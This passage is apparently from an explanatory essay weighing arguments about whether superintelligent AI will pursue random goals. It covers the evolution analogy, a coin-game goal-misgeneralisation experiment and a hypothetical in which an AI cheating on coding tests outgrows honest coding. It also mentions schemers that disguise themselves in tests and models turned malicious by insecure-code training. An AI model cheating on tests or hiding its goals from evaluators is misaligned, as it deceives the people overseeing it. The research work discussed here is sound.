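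The comparison with evolution is evidence, but it is a single case, and critics dispute how similar evolution is to AI training. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* points out that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, while AI training adjusts every parameter directly. *IABIED Book Review* replies that one common method of training AI also has two levels. Developers first train a model of people's preferences and then use it to train the AI, much as evolution shaped the brain's rewards, which in turn shape what a person learns.

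*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a 2025 post at the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that the argument proves too much, since the values of our human descendants will change too. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, published in The Argument, argues that the book hardly defends its assumption that nobody can soon build superintelligent AI without giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals. If that assumption is wrong, premises about which long-term goals an AI will have don't apply to every superintelligent system.

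*Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* offers another defence, which doesn't rely on the size of the space. It argues that training keeps the parts of a network that are good at achieving goals and alters or replaces the rest. The goals that the old parts produced together may then disappear, and a different agent with different goals may take over later in training. Researchers could look for this in existing models by checking whether a goal survives further training.

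### Evidence that could replace the count

A video game experiment shows what better evidence might look like. Langosco and colleagues trained an AI on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end. The AI learned to go right, and it usually missed the coin when they moved it. According to a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay, putting the coin in a random place in just a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem.

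Both sides can cite this result. The AI learned the wrong goal when the training data couldn't distinguish it from the right one. With the mixed levels, it learned to collect the coin, even though astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted those levels. Nobody could have predicted either outcome by counting the rules that fit the training data.

Researchers could train a thousand copies of a system on the same ambiguous data and record how often each goal appears. This would count the minds that training produces instead of all possible minds, and the frequencies would estimate how likely each goal is. Repeating the experiment with larger models and different data would show whether the frequencies are stable. Schemers would be the hardest to count, because they would try to look like the other systems in any test they recognised, which the video-game AI could not do.

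A forecaster can also reason about what training rewards. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* does this with a causal diagram for an AI that learns to write code and is rewarded for passing tests and for getting high scores from a second model. The forecaster works out what a given pattern of thinking would lead the AI to do, and from that how strongly training would select for that pattern.

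A hypothetical example shows why differences in reward could matter more than the starting odds. Suppose honest coding begins with nine times as much influence on the AI's behaviour as cheating on the tests, and each round of training multiplies a pattern's influence by its average reward, which is 0.8 for honesty and 0.9 for cheating. After 20 rounds the ratio has fallen from 9 to about 0.85, so cheating is slightly ahead. If both patterns earned the same reward, the ratio would stay at 9 however long training lasted. Scheming is most worrying when it earns the same reward as honesty, because the outcome then depends entirely on the starting odds.

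The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reasons similarly, although he starts from Yudkowsky's picture. *The space of minds* describes animal intelligence as a single point or a small cloud in a large space, then lists pressures that put it there, such as danger, competition for status and life in groups. Different pressures shape AI, which gives Karpathy a reason to expect it to differ from animals regardless of how large the space is.

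Experiments on current models can at least show which traits training tends to link. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in another supplement to their book, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* It discusses the finding by Betley and colleagues that training on insecure code made models malicious in general. If bad behaviour spreads, good behaviour might too, and Yudkowsky and Soares call the result "a positive update, albeit a minor one".

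They doubt that it will help with superintelligence, for two reasons. A model's internal direction for "goodness" may only roughly match what people value, so an AI that pursued it to the limit could still do great harm. And a model that has a concept of goodness, or plays a good character, is not necessarily motivated by goodness. Researchers can investigate both doubts in existing models. For example, they can push a model much further than usual along such a direction and ask people to judge the results, or check whether the model still behaves well when it takes on a different persona.
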